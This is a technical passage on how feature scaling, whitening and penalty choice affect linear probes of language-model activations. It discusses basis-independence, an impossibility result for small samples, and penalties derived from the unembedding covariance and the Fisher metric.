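Larsson and Wallin then tested the lasso on noisy simulated data with 500 examples and 1000 features, 20 of which had a true coefficient of 1. The share of ones in these 20 features ranged from 50% to 99%. Without scaling, the estimate for the feature with 99% ones was consistently zero. Scaling reduced the bias but made the estimates for unbalanced features more variable, because it also magnifies the noise. They suggest choosing the amount of scaling by validation, as with λ.

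The choice of scaling can matter a great deal for interpretation. On *triazines*, a chemical dataset, the lasso was fitted once with standardised features and once with each feature divided by its largest absolute value, with λ chosen by cross-validation both times. The five features with the largest coefficients under standardisation all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling. Prediction error on this dataset was also sensitive to the scaling, but on *eunite2001* both lasso and ridge could reach a low error with every amount of scaling tested.

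Many ReLU neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents are zero on most inputs, so they resemble unbalanced binary features. An L1 probe on unscaled latents probably tends to leave out the rare ones. If a researcher concludes from such a probe that a concept doesn't depend on some rare latent, the fit is worth repeating with another scaling.

### What published probes do

Tsatsos standardises residual-stream activations and fits logistic regression with an inverse penalty strength of C = 1, the scikit-learn default. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answer will be truthful, uses the same settings on attention-head activations, with the liblinear solver.

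*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) joins activations from three layers and four passes through the network into one vector with 24,576 coordinates. It standardises the coordinates, reduces them with principal component analysis, and chooses both the number of components and the penalty strength by cross-validation. Some scaling is sensible because the layer with the largest activations would otherwise dominate the components. Using a single scaling factor for all the coordinates from the same layer and pass would also prevent this, without making the probe depend on rotations within a layer.

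Other researchers leave the activations as they are. The linear probes that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini do not transform the activations before computing and averaging the scores. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tries eight penalty strengths from 0.001 to 10,000 on validation data, a range that should be wide enough to compensate for large differences in overall scale. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) fits a ridge classifier with strong regularisation at almost every layer (31 layers for Llama-3.1-8B) and combines the scores with a logistic regression. Because the penalty is strong, differences in scale between layers could affect these scores considerably.

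The same setting can mean very different penalties. Scikit-learn adds up the logistic losses instead of averaging them, and it halves the sum of squared weights, so its C corresponds to

λ = 1/(2nC)

in the notation used here. For its ridge regression, whose strength parameter α is 1 by default, λ = α/n. Doubling the number of examples therefore halves the penalty relative to the average loss, even if the researcher changes nothing else. Neither method standardises the features by default.

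Tsatsos trains each probe on 375 or 400 prompts, so C = 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.0013, which is a light penalty for coordinates with unit variance. Many planes separate the two classes because the activations have between 3584 and 5120 coordinates, and the fit will tend towards the plane with the widest margin. Standardising changes the distances that define this margin, so it can affect the probe even with a light penalty.

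It may also affect Tsatsos's comparison with classifiers that see only the text of the prompt. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text classifier on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. Both kinds of classifier used C = 1, but the text classifiers' features were weighted counts of words or characters. If each prompt's counts are scaled to unit length, the default in scikit-learn, their total variance is at most 1, compared with 3584 or more for the standardised activations. Relative to total variance, the penalty on the text classifiers would then be thousands of times heavier. The probes' advantage may still be real, but tuning C separately for each classifier would make the comparison fairer.

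Tsatsos rightly keeps the original means and standard deviations when he applies a probe to a successor of the model on which he trained it. These are part of the probe, because the weight on each raw coordinate is the fitted weight divided by that coordinate's standard deviation. If an auditor recomputed the standard deviations on the new model, the probe's direction would change even without retraining. Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned between the original models and their successors. He divided both models' activations by the original model's standard deviations and found angles of 17 to 35 degrees. These angles also depend on the scaling, although Tsatsos reports that other scalings give similar results.

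### Choosing a scaling for each part of the network

When a claim is about what a network represents, a natural rule is to choose a scaling that cancels the changes of basis the network's weights can absorb, without adding dependence on other changes of basis.

Standardised ridge is unaffected by the reordering and rescaling that ReLU neurons allow, so it suits them well, apart from the problem with rarely active neurons. It also suits the output of RMSNorm if the probe should be the same whether or not the learned scale has been folded into the next matrix.

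In the residual stream, the model's weights can absorb rotations, reflections and a common scale, so it is better to scale all coordinates by one factor than to standardise each separately. If a few coordinates dominate the variance, it is safer to try a wide search over λ before standardising. A researcher who still wants to standardise could refit the probe after randomly rotating the activations. A large drop in accuracy would show that the probe benefits from this checkpoint's particular axes, which is fine for a monitor but weakens a more general claim about the model.

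Queries and keys with rotary encoding need to be scaled one pair of coordinates at a time, because their weights can absorb one rotation and one scale for each pair. Dividing both coordinates of a pair by the square root of the sum of their variances cancels the scale, and the rotation doesn't change that sum.

None of these scalings removes the basis dependence for value vectors, or for the averages of them that attention heads compute, because the model's weights can compensate for any invertible linear map of these vectors. Standardising each coordinate of a head's activations, as *HalluTracer* does, removes the dependence on each coordinate's scale but not on how the coordinates are mixed. Removing both requires a transformation that uses the correlations between coordinates, such as whitening.

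## Whitening and penalties on predictions

Whitening is a linear map that gives the activations an identity covariance matrix. If their original covariance C is invertible, one such map is C^(−1/2), which rescales the activations to unit variance along every principal axis. Standardising only equalises the variances of the coordinates, whereas whitening also removes the correlations between them.

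Whitening the activations makes a ridge probe basis-independent. Suppose the matrix P whitens h and P' whitens Ah. Then Q = P'AP⁻¹ turns the first set of whitened activations into the second. Both sets have identity covariance, so QQᵀ = I. Q is therefore a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect ridge. With λ = 1, the probe in the opening example is (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates, with or without the stretch by 10. In the shear example it is (0.3, 0) in both bases, so the unrelated feature gets no weight.

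### Three routes to the same probe

In the original units, the squared norm of the whitened weights is uᵀCu, which is the variance of the probe's scores on the training examples. Ridge on whitened activations therefore minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − uᵀhᵢ)² + λuᵀCu.

Setting the gradient to zero gives (1 + λ)Cu = c, and so

u = C⁻¹c/(1 + λ).

Penalising the size of the predictions gives the same probe without whitening. Ham and Rothman do this for ordinary regression. Their predictions are a weighted average of the least-squares predictions and the mean label, with a weight of γ = 1/(1 + λ) on least squares.

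The same formula follows from a Bayesian method, Zellner's g-prior, which puts a normal prior on the weights with mean zero and covariance gσ²(HᵀH)⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and g is a positive number. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) derives this prior from the requirement that a linear change of the features not change the conclusions about the scores. The posterior mean is g/(g + 1) times the least-squares weights, so g = 1/λ gives the formula above. *Approximate Bayesian Model Selection with the Deviance Statistic* (2013) interprets n/g as the size of an imaginary earlier sample in which every example had the same label. Setting λ = 1 is then like adding as many uninformative examples as there are real ones.

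With the logistic loss, penalising uᵀCu still gives a basis-independent probe if C is invertible, but λ affects the probe's direction. As λ grows, the direction approaches C⁻¹c, the least-squares direction. If a plane separates the classes, then as λ approaches 0 the direction approaches the one with the widest margin in whitened coordinates. *Mixtures of g-priors in Generalized Linear Models* (2015) instead uses a covariance matrix weighted using the unpenalised fit. This prior is also basis-independent, because the unpenalised fit gives the same scores in every basis, but that fit doesn't exist when a plane separates the classes.

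### The direction stays that of least squares

Ridge shrinks the least-squares weights most along low-variance axes, whereas a penalty on predictions multiplies every component by 1/(1 + λ). This scaling shrinks the scores but keeps their ranking, so AUROC is the same at every λ and can't be used to choose it. The same is true of accuracy at a threshold of zero when the classes are equally common.

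People often add a penalty to stop the probe from fitting noise along directions with little variance. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 1 and 99 with variance 0.01, and there are 200 training examples. The label is one of these coordinates, rescaled to variance 1, plus noise with variance 1. The table gives the expected squared difference between the probe's scores on the training examples and the noiseless label, using the best λ for each method and leaving out the intercept.

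| Method | Label follows the large-variance coordinate | Label follows a small-variance coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty on predictions | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ridge | 0.016 | 0.34 |

Without a penalty, every coordinate adds 1/200 to the error, however small its variance. Penalising the predictions shrinks all these contributions and the signal by the same factor. Ridge nearly removes 99 of the contributions, and it hardly shrinks the signal if the signal lies along the large coordinate. A basis-independent method can't have this advantage, because rescaling the coordinates turns one column of the table into the other.

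Ham and Rothman derive the best weight on least squares. In the notation used here it is

γ = S/(S + σ²r/n),

where S is the variance of the noiseless labels and r is the rank of the centred activations. In the example this is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, or λ = 0.5. They estimate γ as 1 − 1/F, where F is the usual statistic for testing a regression against a constant, and set it to zero if F is below 1.

In simulations with 300 examples and 75 to 250 columns, this estimate generally beat ridge when the signal was strong but did slightly worse when it was weak. Unless the signal was weak, fitted value shrinkage was also more sensitive to the choice of λ, because the range of values with nearly the lowest error was much narrower than for ridge.

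Ham and Rothman also rotated the columns at random, after which ridge did significantly worse than both their method and least squares. This doesn't contradict the rule that rotations don't affect ridge, because they standardised the columns before each ridge fit, and the rotation mixed the constant column with the others, so the transformed data no longer had a separate intercept. The experiment is therefore evidence about a common way of running ridge regression, not about the ridge penalty itself.

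On three real datasets, with 161 to 517 examples and 9 to 20 columns, fitted value shrinkage and ridge were about equally accurate. For the area burned by forest fires, the mean squared error was 2.00 with fitted value shrinkage, 2.02 with ridge and 2.18 with least squares. In a dataset of diamond prices, choosing another reference category changed ridge's error from 1.267 to 1.262, while the error of fitted value shrinkage stayed at 1.254. Invariance did little harm to accuracy here, but these datasets have many more examples than columns, unlike most probing datasets.

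### Penalties on logits

For a linear probe, the logits are the scores. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, study classifiers whose loss for each example is (1 − α) times the logistic loss plus α times a convex penalty on the logit, such as its square. For centred activations, the average squared logit is uᵀCu, so the squared penalty is again a penalty on predictions. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards slightly less than full confidence, belongs to the same family.

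The penalty gives each example a finite best score, and training pulls the scores of each class towards that value. Fisher's discriminant gives the tightest clusters of scores relative to the distance between them. Beck and colleagues prove that the fit has exactly the same direction as Fisher's discriminant if the data are normally distributed, or if the loss is quadratic and there are more examples than coordinates.

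They also prove that, with more examples than coordinates, rescaling the noise perpendicular to the signal doesn't change the test accuracy. This is a special case of basis-independence, because dividing the corresponding weights by the same factor restores every score. An unpenalised logistic probe loses this property once a plane separates the classes. For randomly labelled points in high dimensions, this happens when the number of coordinates, d, exceeds half the number of examples, n.

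Beck and colleagues tested this on real features by training linear classifiers on the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy jumped as soon as α was above zero and then levelled off. They then rescaled the part of each activation perpendicular to the space spanned by the class means. The unpenalised classifier became much less accurate, while the penalised one lost less accuracy. The experiment supports the theory for one image model, but the theory does not apply when there are fewer examples than coordinates.

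### Why basis-independence fails with too few examples

No linear probe that learns anything can be basis-independent under every invertible map if the training activations don't span the space. The proof takes one activation t outside their span. Some invertible matrix A leaves every training activation unchanged and doubles t. (To construct it, take a basis of the span, add t and enough other vectors to complete the basis, and let A double t and fix the rest.)

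The transformed training set is identical to the original one, so the method returns the same score function f. But basis-independence requires the new function to give At the score that the old one gave t. Therefore

f(2t) = f(t).

If f is linear without an intercept, f(2t) also equals 2f(t), so f(t) = 0. Any activation s inside the span is the difference between s + t and t, which both lie outside it, so f(s) = 0 too. With an intercept, the same argument shows that the weights are zero. In both cases, the probe gives every input the same score, including the training examples.

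The earlier training set has (1, 2) labelled 1 and (−1, −2) labelled −1. A linear map that fixes (1, 2) and doubles (1, −1) leaves both training points unchanged, so the method must give (1, −1) and (2, −2) the same score. Other maps fix (1, 2) and multiply (1, −1) by 100 or −100, so (100, −100) and (−100, 100) must also get that score.

Even if only the predicted labels have to stay the same when t is multiplied by a factor, the weights must give t no influence on the score. Otherwise, multiplying t by a large positive number and by a large negative number would produce opposite labels. The same holds with random initialisation, because the scores must then follow the same distribution whatever the factor, which is only possible if the contribution of t is always zero.

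The result applies to every dataset with n below d. If the method must also ignore constant shifts, it needs at least d + 1 examples, because n centred examples span at most n − 1 dimensions. Barenholtz's 200 sentences about pain and other states are far too few for a language model's activations.

### The pseudo-inverse and other apparent ways out

When C is singular, whitening software may use a pseudo-inverse, which rescales only the directions with non-zero variance. This is equivalent to projecting a new activation perpendicularly onto the span of the training activations before scoring it, and the original basis determines which directions are perpendicular. The resulting ridge probe is the minimum-norm fit divided by 1 + λ. As λ goes to zero, the ridge probes for the two training examples above approach the ones that gradient descent reached earlier, which differed between the original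 and stretched bases.

Ham and Rothman use the pseudo-inverse too. If the n training activations are linearly independent, their predictions for the training examples are

γyᵢ + (1 − γ)ȳ,

where ȳ is the mean label. The activations don't appear in this formula, so for a fixed γ the training predictions are the same in every basis, but for an uninteresting reason. The predictions for new inputs do depend on the basis. In simulations with 200 examples and 300 columns, a random rotation made no significant difference to the method's performance. But rotations don't affect minimum-norm fits anyway, so stretching the columns would have been a harder test.

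A more robust estimate of the covariance doesn't solve the problem. *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods* (2014) defines a scatter matrix as an estimate V that becomes AVAᵀ when h becomes Ah + b, as the covariance does. If A leaves every vector in the span of the training activations unchanged and doubles a set of directions that completes the space, the data stay the same, so V = AVAᵀ. This is possible only if V gives those extra directions no variance, so V has no inverse either. Dudley (2006), in *Some facts about functionals of location and scatter*, proves that if the rule must also hold for singular A, every such estimator in two or more dimensions is a multiple of the sample covariance.

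The same limit applies to measures of similarity between networks. Let X and Y be two layers of equal width, and suppose that each layer's activation vectors for the same n examples are linearly independent. Some invertible linear map then turns the activations of X into those of Y. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, conclude that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, such as CCA, must assign X and Y the same similarity to any third layer. They point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples, so comparing these layers with such a measure could require more data than training the network did.

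Kornblith and colleagues argue against using such a measure even when there is enough data. In their experiments, networks trained from different initial weights had similar leading principal components, so the variances carry information that the measure would ignore. They recommend a measure that ignores only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale.

Every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate scale for each coordinate, followed by another rotation or reflection. A method that is unaffected by rotations, reflections and separate scales is therefore unaffected by every invertible map. Making standardised ridge unaffected by rotations as well would not repair it, because with n below d the resulting probe would give every input the same score.

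### What whitening does to accuracy

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth et al., 2021) shows that whitening can also harm nonlinear models. Its theorem covers any model trained by gradient descent with a fully connected first layer whose random initial weights favour no direction. Linear probes trained this way are the simplest case. Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to the first layer's weights, so it changes the layer's outputs only through inner products between inputs. The model's predictions can therefore depend on the inputs only through the Gram matrix of the training and test inputs together.

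How much whitening removes from this matrix depends on n and d:

- If the training and test inputs together number at most d, and the researcher whitens them together, the Gram matrix becomes the identity. The predictions then contain no information about the test labels.
- If the researcher computes the whitening map from at most d training inputs, only the training part of the matrix becomes the identity. The inner products between training and test inputs still vary, so the model can interpolate between training examples.
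- If n is above d, whitening reduces the numbers needed to describe the Gram matrix from nd − d(d − 1)/2 to (n − d)d. The difference is d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in a covariance matrix.

An unpenalised least-squares fit doesn't depend on the variances that whitening removes, because it reaches the same scores in every basis. Stopping early makes the result depend on them, because gradient descent fits directions with large variance faster, whereas after whitening it fits all directions at the same rate.

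Wadia and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to 512 features of CIFAR-10 photographs, taken from a convolutional network with random weights, and stopped training where the validation error was lowest. When they whitened all the inputs together, accuracy was at chance as long as the dataset had fewer images than features. When they computed the whitening transform from the training images alone, accuracy was better than chance but consistently lower than without whitening, and it recovered only gradually as the dataset grew. For three-layer networks trained on the pixels, a 20% gap between accuracy with and without whitening remained even with about ten times as many images as input coordinates.

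These experiments are good evidence that variance can carry useful information, but a random convolutional network is a poor stand-in for a language model. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) is more relevant because it reports tests on sentence embeddings (one vector per text) from eight models. For every model, whitening lowered classification accuracy on all seven datasets, often by a lot. An unpenalised least-squares classifier with enough examples would have made the same predictions with or without whitening, so the drops in accuracy probably come from regularisation, early stopping or numerical error, and they might be smaller with another training procedure. Activations from a middle layer could also behave differently from sentence embeddings.

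Whitening often helps when embeddings are compared directly, without a trained classifier. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) compares sentences by the similarity of their embeddings and checks the results against human ratings. Across seven datasets, whitening raised BERT's average score from 63.0 to 67.8 and RoBERTa's from 59.5 to 67.2, although both models' scores fell on one dataset. The similarity measure has no trained weights that could adapt to unequal variances, so whitening can correct a poor metric. A trained classifier can adapt its weights, and whitening may remove a useful preference for large-variance directions.

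### Using unlabelled activations

The impossibility proof applies to all the activations that the fitting method uses, and these don't all need labels. A researcher can run a language model on a large collection of texts, compute a covariance matrix C* from more than d unlabelled activations, and fit the probe to the few labelled ones with the penalty λuᵀC*u. The probe is

u = (C + λC*)⁻¹c,

which is basis-independent even with n below d, as long as the unlabelled activations span the space.

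Unlike the penalty uᵀCu, this one changes the direction of the probe, because C* differs from C. In the earlier example with 100 labelled examples and 1000 coordinates, ridge was 50.1% accurate, and almost 100% accurate once the concept's coordinate was 100 times larger. When C* is the exact covariance, the accuracy is about 62% to 63% in both cases, depending on λ. The result no longer depends on the units. It is better than ridge in the original basis but far worse than ridge in the rescaled one.

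Whitening also needs an accurate estimate of C*. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, d is 4096 and the researcher has 8192 unlabelled activations. The estimated variances along the principal axes range from about 0.09 to 2.9, although they should all be 1. Whitening scales up the activations along the direction with the smallest estimate so much that their variance on new inputs is about 12. With 100 times as many activations as coordinates, the estimates range from 0.81 to 1.21. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) warns of a related numerical problem with word embeddings, where whitening multiplies by the inverses of very small singular values.

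Wadia and colleagues computed the whitening map from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, regardless of how many they trained on. Accuracy was slightly higher than when they computed the map from the training images alone, but lower than without whitening. More data can make the covariance estimate accurate, but whitening still removes the preference for large-variance directions. The choice of unlabelled texts also matters, since a covariance matrix estimated from news articles could differ from one estimated from computer code.

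### Shrinking the covariance towards the identity

A common compromise is to whiten with

(1 − m)C + mτI

instead of C, where τ = tr(C)/d is the average variance and m is between 0 and 1. Directions with variance far above mτ/(1 − m) end up with nearly equal variance, while those far below it keep their relative sizes. The matrix has an inverse for any positive m, even with few examples. Sun and Babu (2014), in *Regularized Tyler's Scatter Estimator*, describe the same benefit for a robust covariance estimate, which otherwise needs more examples than dimensions.

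Using the identity matrix makes the method depend on the original basis again. Rotations and reflections don't affect the result, and because of τ, neither does scaling all the features by the same factor, but every other change of basis does.

For least squares, this partial whitening gives nothing that ridge couldn't. The probe is u = (aC + bI)⁻¹c, with a = 1 + λ(1 − m) and b = λmτ. This is the form that Harvey and colleagues use to compare similarity measures. Taking out the factor a gives

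u = (1/a)(C + (b/a)I)⁻¹c,

which is an ordinary ridge probe with a penalty strength of b/a, divided by a. In the shear example with λ = 1 and m = 0.1, the angle between the probes from the two bases falls from 18 degrees to about 4, but a lighter ridge penalty would have done the same. A researcher who chooses λ by AUROC can therefore skip the whitening.

The two penalties have different effects with a logistic loss, or if the covariance in the penalty comes from unlabelled activations. Then m determines how strongly the probe favours large-variance directions in the original basis, and validation data can help to choose it. If the best m is close to zero, the original basis does little to improve the probe.

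Wadia and colleagues found that an intermediate value can work best in a related setting. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images with an optimiser that divides each step by (1 − m)B + mI, where B measures the curvature of the loss. Setting m = 1 gives plain gradient descent for any model, and in linear least squares, m = 0 is equivalent to whitening the inputs. With m at about 0.5, the test loss was lower than with plain gradient descent. They suggest that equalising the leading directions helped on this dataset, but equalising all of them did harm.

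### Keeping only the leading principal components

A researcher can also keep only the k principal components with the largest variance and whiten those. If k is well below n, the data determine their weights. In the example with 100 coordinates and 200 examples, keeping one component gives an error of about 0.005 if the label follows the large-variance coordinate, compared with 0.016 for ridge. If the label follows one of the small coordinates, the fit misses it and the error is about 1.

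The basis affects this method by determining which components it keeps. In the earlier example, the features have variances of 9 and 1 and the label is h₁/3 + h₂. With k = 1, the fit keeps only h₁, and the unpenalised probe is (1/3, 0). Multiplying h₂ by 10 raises its variance to 100, so the fit keeps only h₂ instead, and the pulled-back probe is (0, 1). Both probes have a correlation of 0.71 with the label, but their scores are uncorrelated. As the basis changes, truncation can switch abruptly from one feature to another, whereas shrinkage towards the identity changes the weights gradually.

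Kornblith and colleagues note the same limitation in SVCCA, a version of CCA that keeps enough components to account for a fixed share of the variance. SVCCA is unaffected by an invertible map only if the map doesn't change which subspace is kept. For a probe, k can be chosen on validation data, but only from the subspaces spanned by the top components in the original basis. Refitting with a few more components is a simple check, because a conclusion that depends on the last component kept probably also depends on the basis.

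How arbitrary these compromises are depends on where the activations come from. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the changes of basis that the weights can absorb don't affect which components lead or how shrinkage with τ treats them. For value vectors, the weights can also absorb a stretch that reverses the order of the components, so two networks with identical outputs could get different probes under either compromise. A penalty based on unlabelled activations avoids this problem, but it treats all whitened directions as equally likely to carry the concept.

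## Penalties taken from the network's own output layer

A penalty based on the covariance of unlabelled activations is basis-independent because that covariance changes along with the activations. Some of the network's own weights also change with the activations. When h becomes Ah, each weight vector w in the next layer becomes A⁻ᵀw. A researcher can compute a penalty from these vectors exactly, without estimating anything from the probe's few examples.

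The output layer of a language model is the simplest place to do this. It stores an unembedding vector g for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product gᵀh with the final activation h is that token's logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product to use when comparing directions among unembedding vectors. The ordinary dot product has no special status, because a change of basis alters it but leaves the model's probabilities the same. They therefore chose an inner product based on what the directions mean.

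Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two separable concepts orthogonal.

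Checking every pair of concepts would be impractical, so Park, Choe and Veitch add an assumption: for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Suppose d separable concepts have directions γ₁, …, γ_d that span the space, and write each centred unembedding vector as a sum of aₖγₖ. The assumption makes the coefficients aₖ uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors is

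S = Σₖ var(aₖ) γₖγₖᵀ.

It follows that γⱼᵀS⁻¹γₖ = 0 for any two different concepts, so uᵀS⁻¹v is a causal inner product.

S⁻¹ isn't the only matrix that makes the concepts orthogonal. Multiplying the squared length of each γₖ by its own positive factor keeps them orthogonal, which leaves d numbers free, and Park, Choe and Veitch say that they have no principle for choosing them. Orthogonality therefore fixes the axes but not the scale along each axis, which is what the stretch by 10 changed in the opening example. Using S⁻¹ sets these scales by convention.

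### From an inner product to a penalty

Park, Choe and Veitch used the inner product to compare concepts and steer the model. Using it to penalise a probe is a derivation from their definition, and it takes only one step, because a probe's weights transform in the same way as an unembedding vector. In the new basis S becomes A⁻ᵀSA⁻¹, its inverse becomes AS⁻¹Aᵀ, and w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so the penalty is

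(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ AS⁻¹Aᵀ (A⁻ᵀw) = wᵀS⁻¹w.

With the squared loss, the probe is w = (C + λS⁻¹)⁻¹c.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is "king" (−2, −1), "queen" (2, −1), "roi" (−2, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). Then S is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. With λ = 1, fitting the four training examples from the opening gives the probe (0.8, 0.5). Stretching the first feature coordinate by 10 shrinks the first coordinate of each unembedding vector to a tenth, so S has entries 0.04 and 1. The fitted probe is then (0.08, 0.5), which is equivalent to (0.8, 0.5) in the original basis. The fifth input, which scored −0.25 in one basis and +0.24 in the other under ordinary ridge, now scores 0.05 in both.

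A researcher who standardises or rotates the activations has to convert the unembedding vectors as well to keep the invariance. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes neither the softmax nor S. Under the conditions of Lee and Kondor's readout theorem, two models with identical outputs therefore give identical probe scores at the final layer.

Penalising wᵀS⁻¹w gives the same scores as fitting an ordinary ridge probe to the model's logits, after subtracting each input's mean logit and dividing by the square root of the vocabulary size. Ridge depends on the activations only through their inner products, and this penalty replaces hᵢᵀhⱼ with hᵢᵀShⱼ, which is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the logits for inputs i and j. Since the logits are the same in every basis, the probe's scores are too.

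### Why small samples are no longer an obstacle

The matrix A in the impossibility proof leaves every training activation unchanged, so a method given only those activations can't distinguish the two bases. But A changes the unembedding vectors, so a method also given S has different inputs in each basis and can return different weights.

When trained on only (1, 2) and (−1, −2), labelled 1 and −1, the minimum-norm probe (the limit as λ goes to zero) gave the new input (1, −1) a score of −0.2 in the original basis and 0.94 after the stretch. In the same limit, the penalty wᵀS⁻¹w with the toy vocabulary above gives weights of (0.5, 0.25) in the original basis and a score of 0.25 in both bases.

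S has an inverse only if the differences between unembedding vectors span the space, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model meets this minimum, with 32,000 tokens and 4096 dimensions. S has no sampling error because it is computed from the whole vocabulary. Whitening with the probe's own few examples, by contrast, can make those examples all equally similar to each other, as a derivation in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) confirms.

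The new penalty's effect on accuracy depends on how strongly the output layer reads the concept. Ordinary ridge was 50.1% accurate in the earlier example with 100 labelled examples and 1000 coordinates. If the unembedding vectors are uncorrelated across coordinates and their standard deviation is 100 times larger along the concept's coordinate than along the others, the penalty has the same effect as stretching that coordinate by a factor of 100, and accuracy is close to 100%. If the standard deviation is instead the same along every coordinate, accuracy stays at 50.1%.

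### Measuring changes by the output probabilities

S weights every token equally, even tokens that the model would never predict in a given context. The Fisher metric F instead weights each token by its predicted probability, and is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under those weights. For a small change δ in the final activation, ½δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the old and new predictions. F equals S when all tokens are equally probable, which happens at h = 0 if the readout has no biases.

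Because F measures changes in activations, a penalty on a readout w must use its inverse, which gives wᵀF⁻¹w. This is the largest value of (wᵀδ)²/(δᵀFδ) over activation changes δ, so a probe has a high penalty if its score can change a lot while the model's predictions hardly change. F transforms as S does, so this penalty is also basis-independent.

Unlike S, F varies from input to input, and it becomes nearly singular when the model is confident. In the toy vocabulary, moving the activation along the gender coordinate makes the model surer that the next word is "queen" or "reine":

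| Final activation | Probability of a female word | Entry of F for gender | Penalty on a gender weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.982 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.005 | 186 |

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens often in practice. If a model gives high probability only to "father" and "uncle", F contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother".

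A probe has one weight vector for all inputs, so it needs a single penalty matrix, which can be obtained by averaging F over many texts. The average transforms correctly under a change of basis because each F does, and it is less likely to be singular than any single F. Averaging the inverses would work badly because a few very confident predictions would dominate.

Park, Nief and colleagues used F for steering, in a method called "dual steering". The usual method adds the probe's weights w to the activation, so its result depends on the basis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that, in two or more dimensions and without further structure, the only basis-independent rule for turning readout directions into activation directions is the one that maps everything to zero. For a linear rule, doubling all the activations is enough to show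 this. The readout direction halves, so the rule's result halves, but an activation direction should double. A metric such as F supplies the missing structure. Dual steering moves the activation in small steps along F⁻¹w, recomputing F at each step.

In tests on the language model Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2, both methods raised the probability of the target concept, but dual steering disturbed unrelated predictions less on all three of the paper's measures. One test aimed to change verbs to the third person. After "to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while the usual method gave much of it to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way. These results suggest that F captures something useful about the final layer, but they don't show that F⁻¹ is a good penalty, since the experiments took the probes as given.

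To handle near-singular cases, the method adds αI to F for a small positive α. This brings back some dependence on the basis, because a change of basis changes F but not I. Adding αS instead would avoid the problem.

One of the probe directions in these experiments needs no penalty. For each input, Park, Nief and colleagues average the unembedding vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The probe direction is the difference between the two classes' means of these averages. It transforms as a readout direction, so the probe is basis-independent however few examples there are. It also resembles the heavily penalised probe above. As λ grows, (C + λS⁻¹)⁻¹c approaches the direction Sδ, where δ is now the difference of class means, and for activations near zero Sδ agrees with the unpenalised direction to first order. Park, Nief and colleagues report that the unpenalised direction works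 as a probe, but they don't compare it with ridge.

### Earlier layers

Most probes use a middle layer, where the unembedding vectors don't multiply the activations directly. The researcher could still use S as a penalty there, because the residual stream has the same number of coordinates throughout, but this would gain little. If the network's weights rotate the whole stream, S rotates too, but ordinary ridge is already unaffected by rotations. If the researcher changes the basis at the probed layer, S doesn't change unless the researcher converts it too, and converting it amounts to keeping the original basis.

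A better approach uses the metric JᵀFJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation at the earlier layer. This metric measures how much a small change at that layer changes the predictions. If the earlier activations h become Ah, J becomes JA⁻¹, so the metric gives the same value for the same change in either basis. *FishBack* (2026) uses such a metric to turn probes into steering vectors at intermediate layers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) defines the same metric for middle layers and notes that it may be singular.

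Computing J in full takes one backward pass per coordinate of the final activation, for every input. A researcher can estimate an average metric with less computation by drawing a next token from the model's predictions, taking the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the earlier activation, and averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself over many texts. This takes one backward pass per sample, but it needs more than d samples, and unlike S, the estimate has sampling error. In a transformer, an activation also affects later tokens through attention, and the next-token metric leaves out those effects unless the researcher includes later predictions.

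The same idea is simpler to apply to value vectors. If z is a head's average value vector and W is its output matrix, the penalty uᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹u does not depend on the basis of the value vectors as long as W has full column rank, because W becomes WA⁻¹ when z becomes Az. Fitting ordinary ridge to Wz instead of z is enough to apply this penalty. Standardising could not remove the dependence on the basis, but this method does, and it needs neither derivatives nor unlabelled text.

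### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

The main evidence that S⁻¹ reflects meaning comes from 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, such as verb tenses, gender and pairs of languages. Park, Choe and Veitch found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related concepts had larger inner products. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to categories such as animals.

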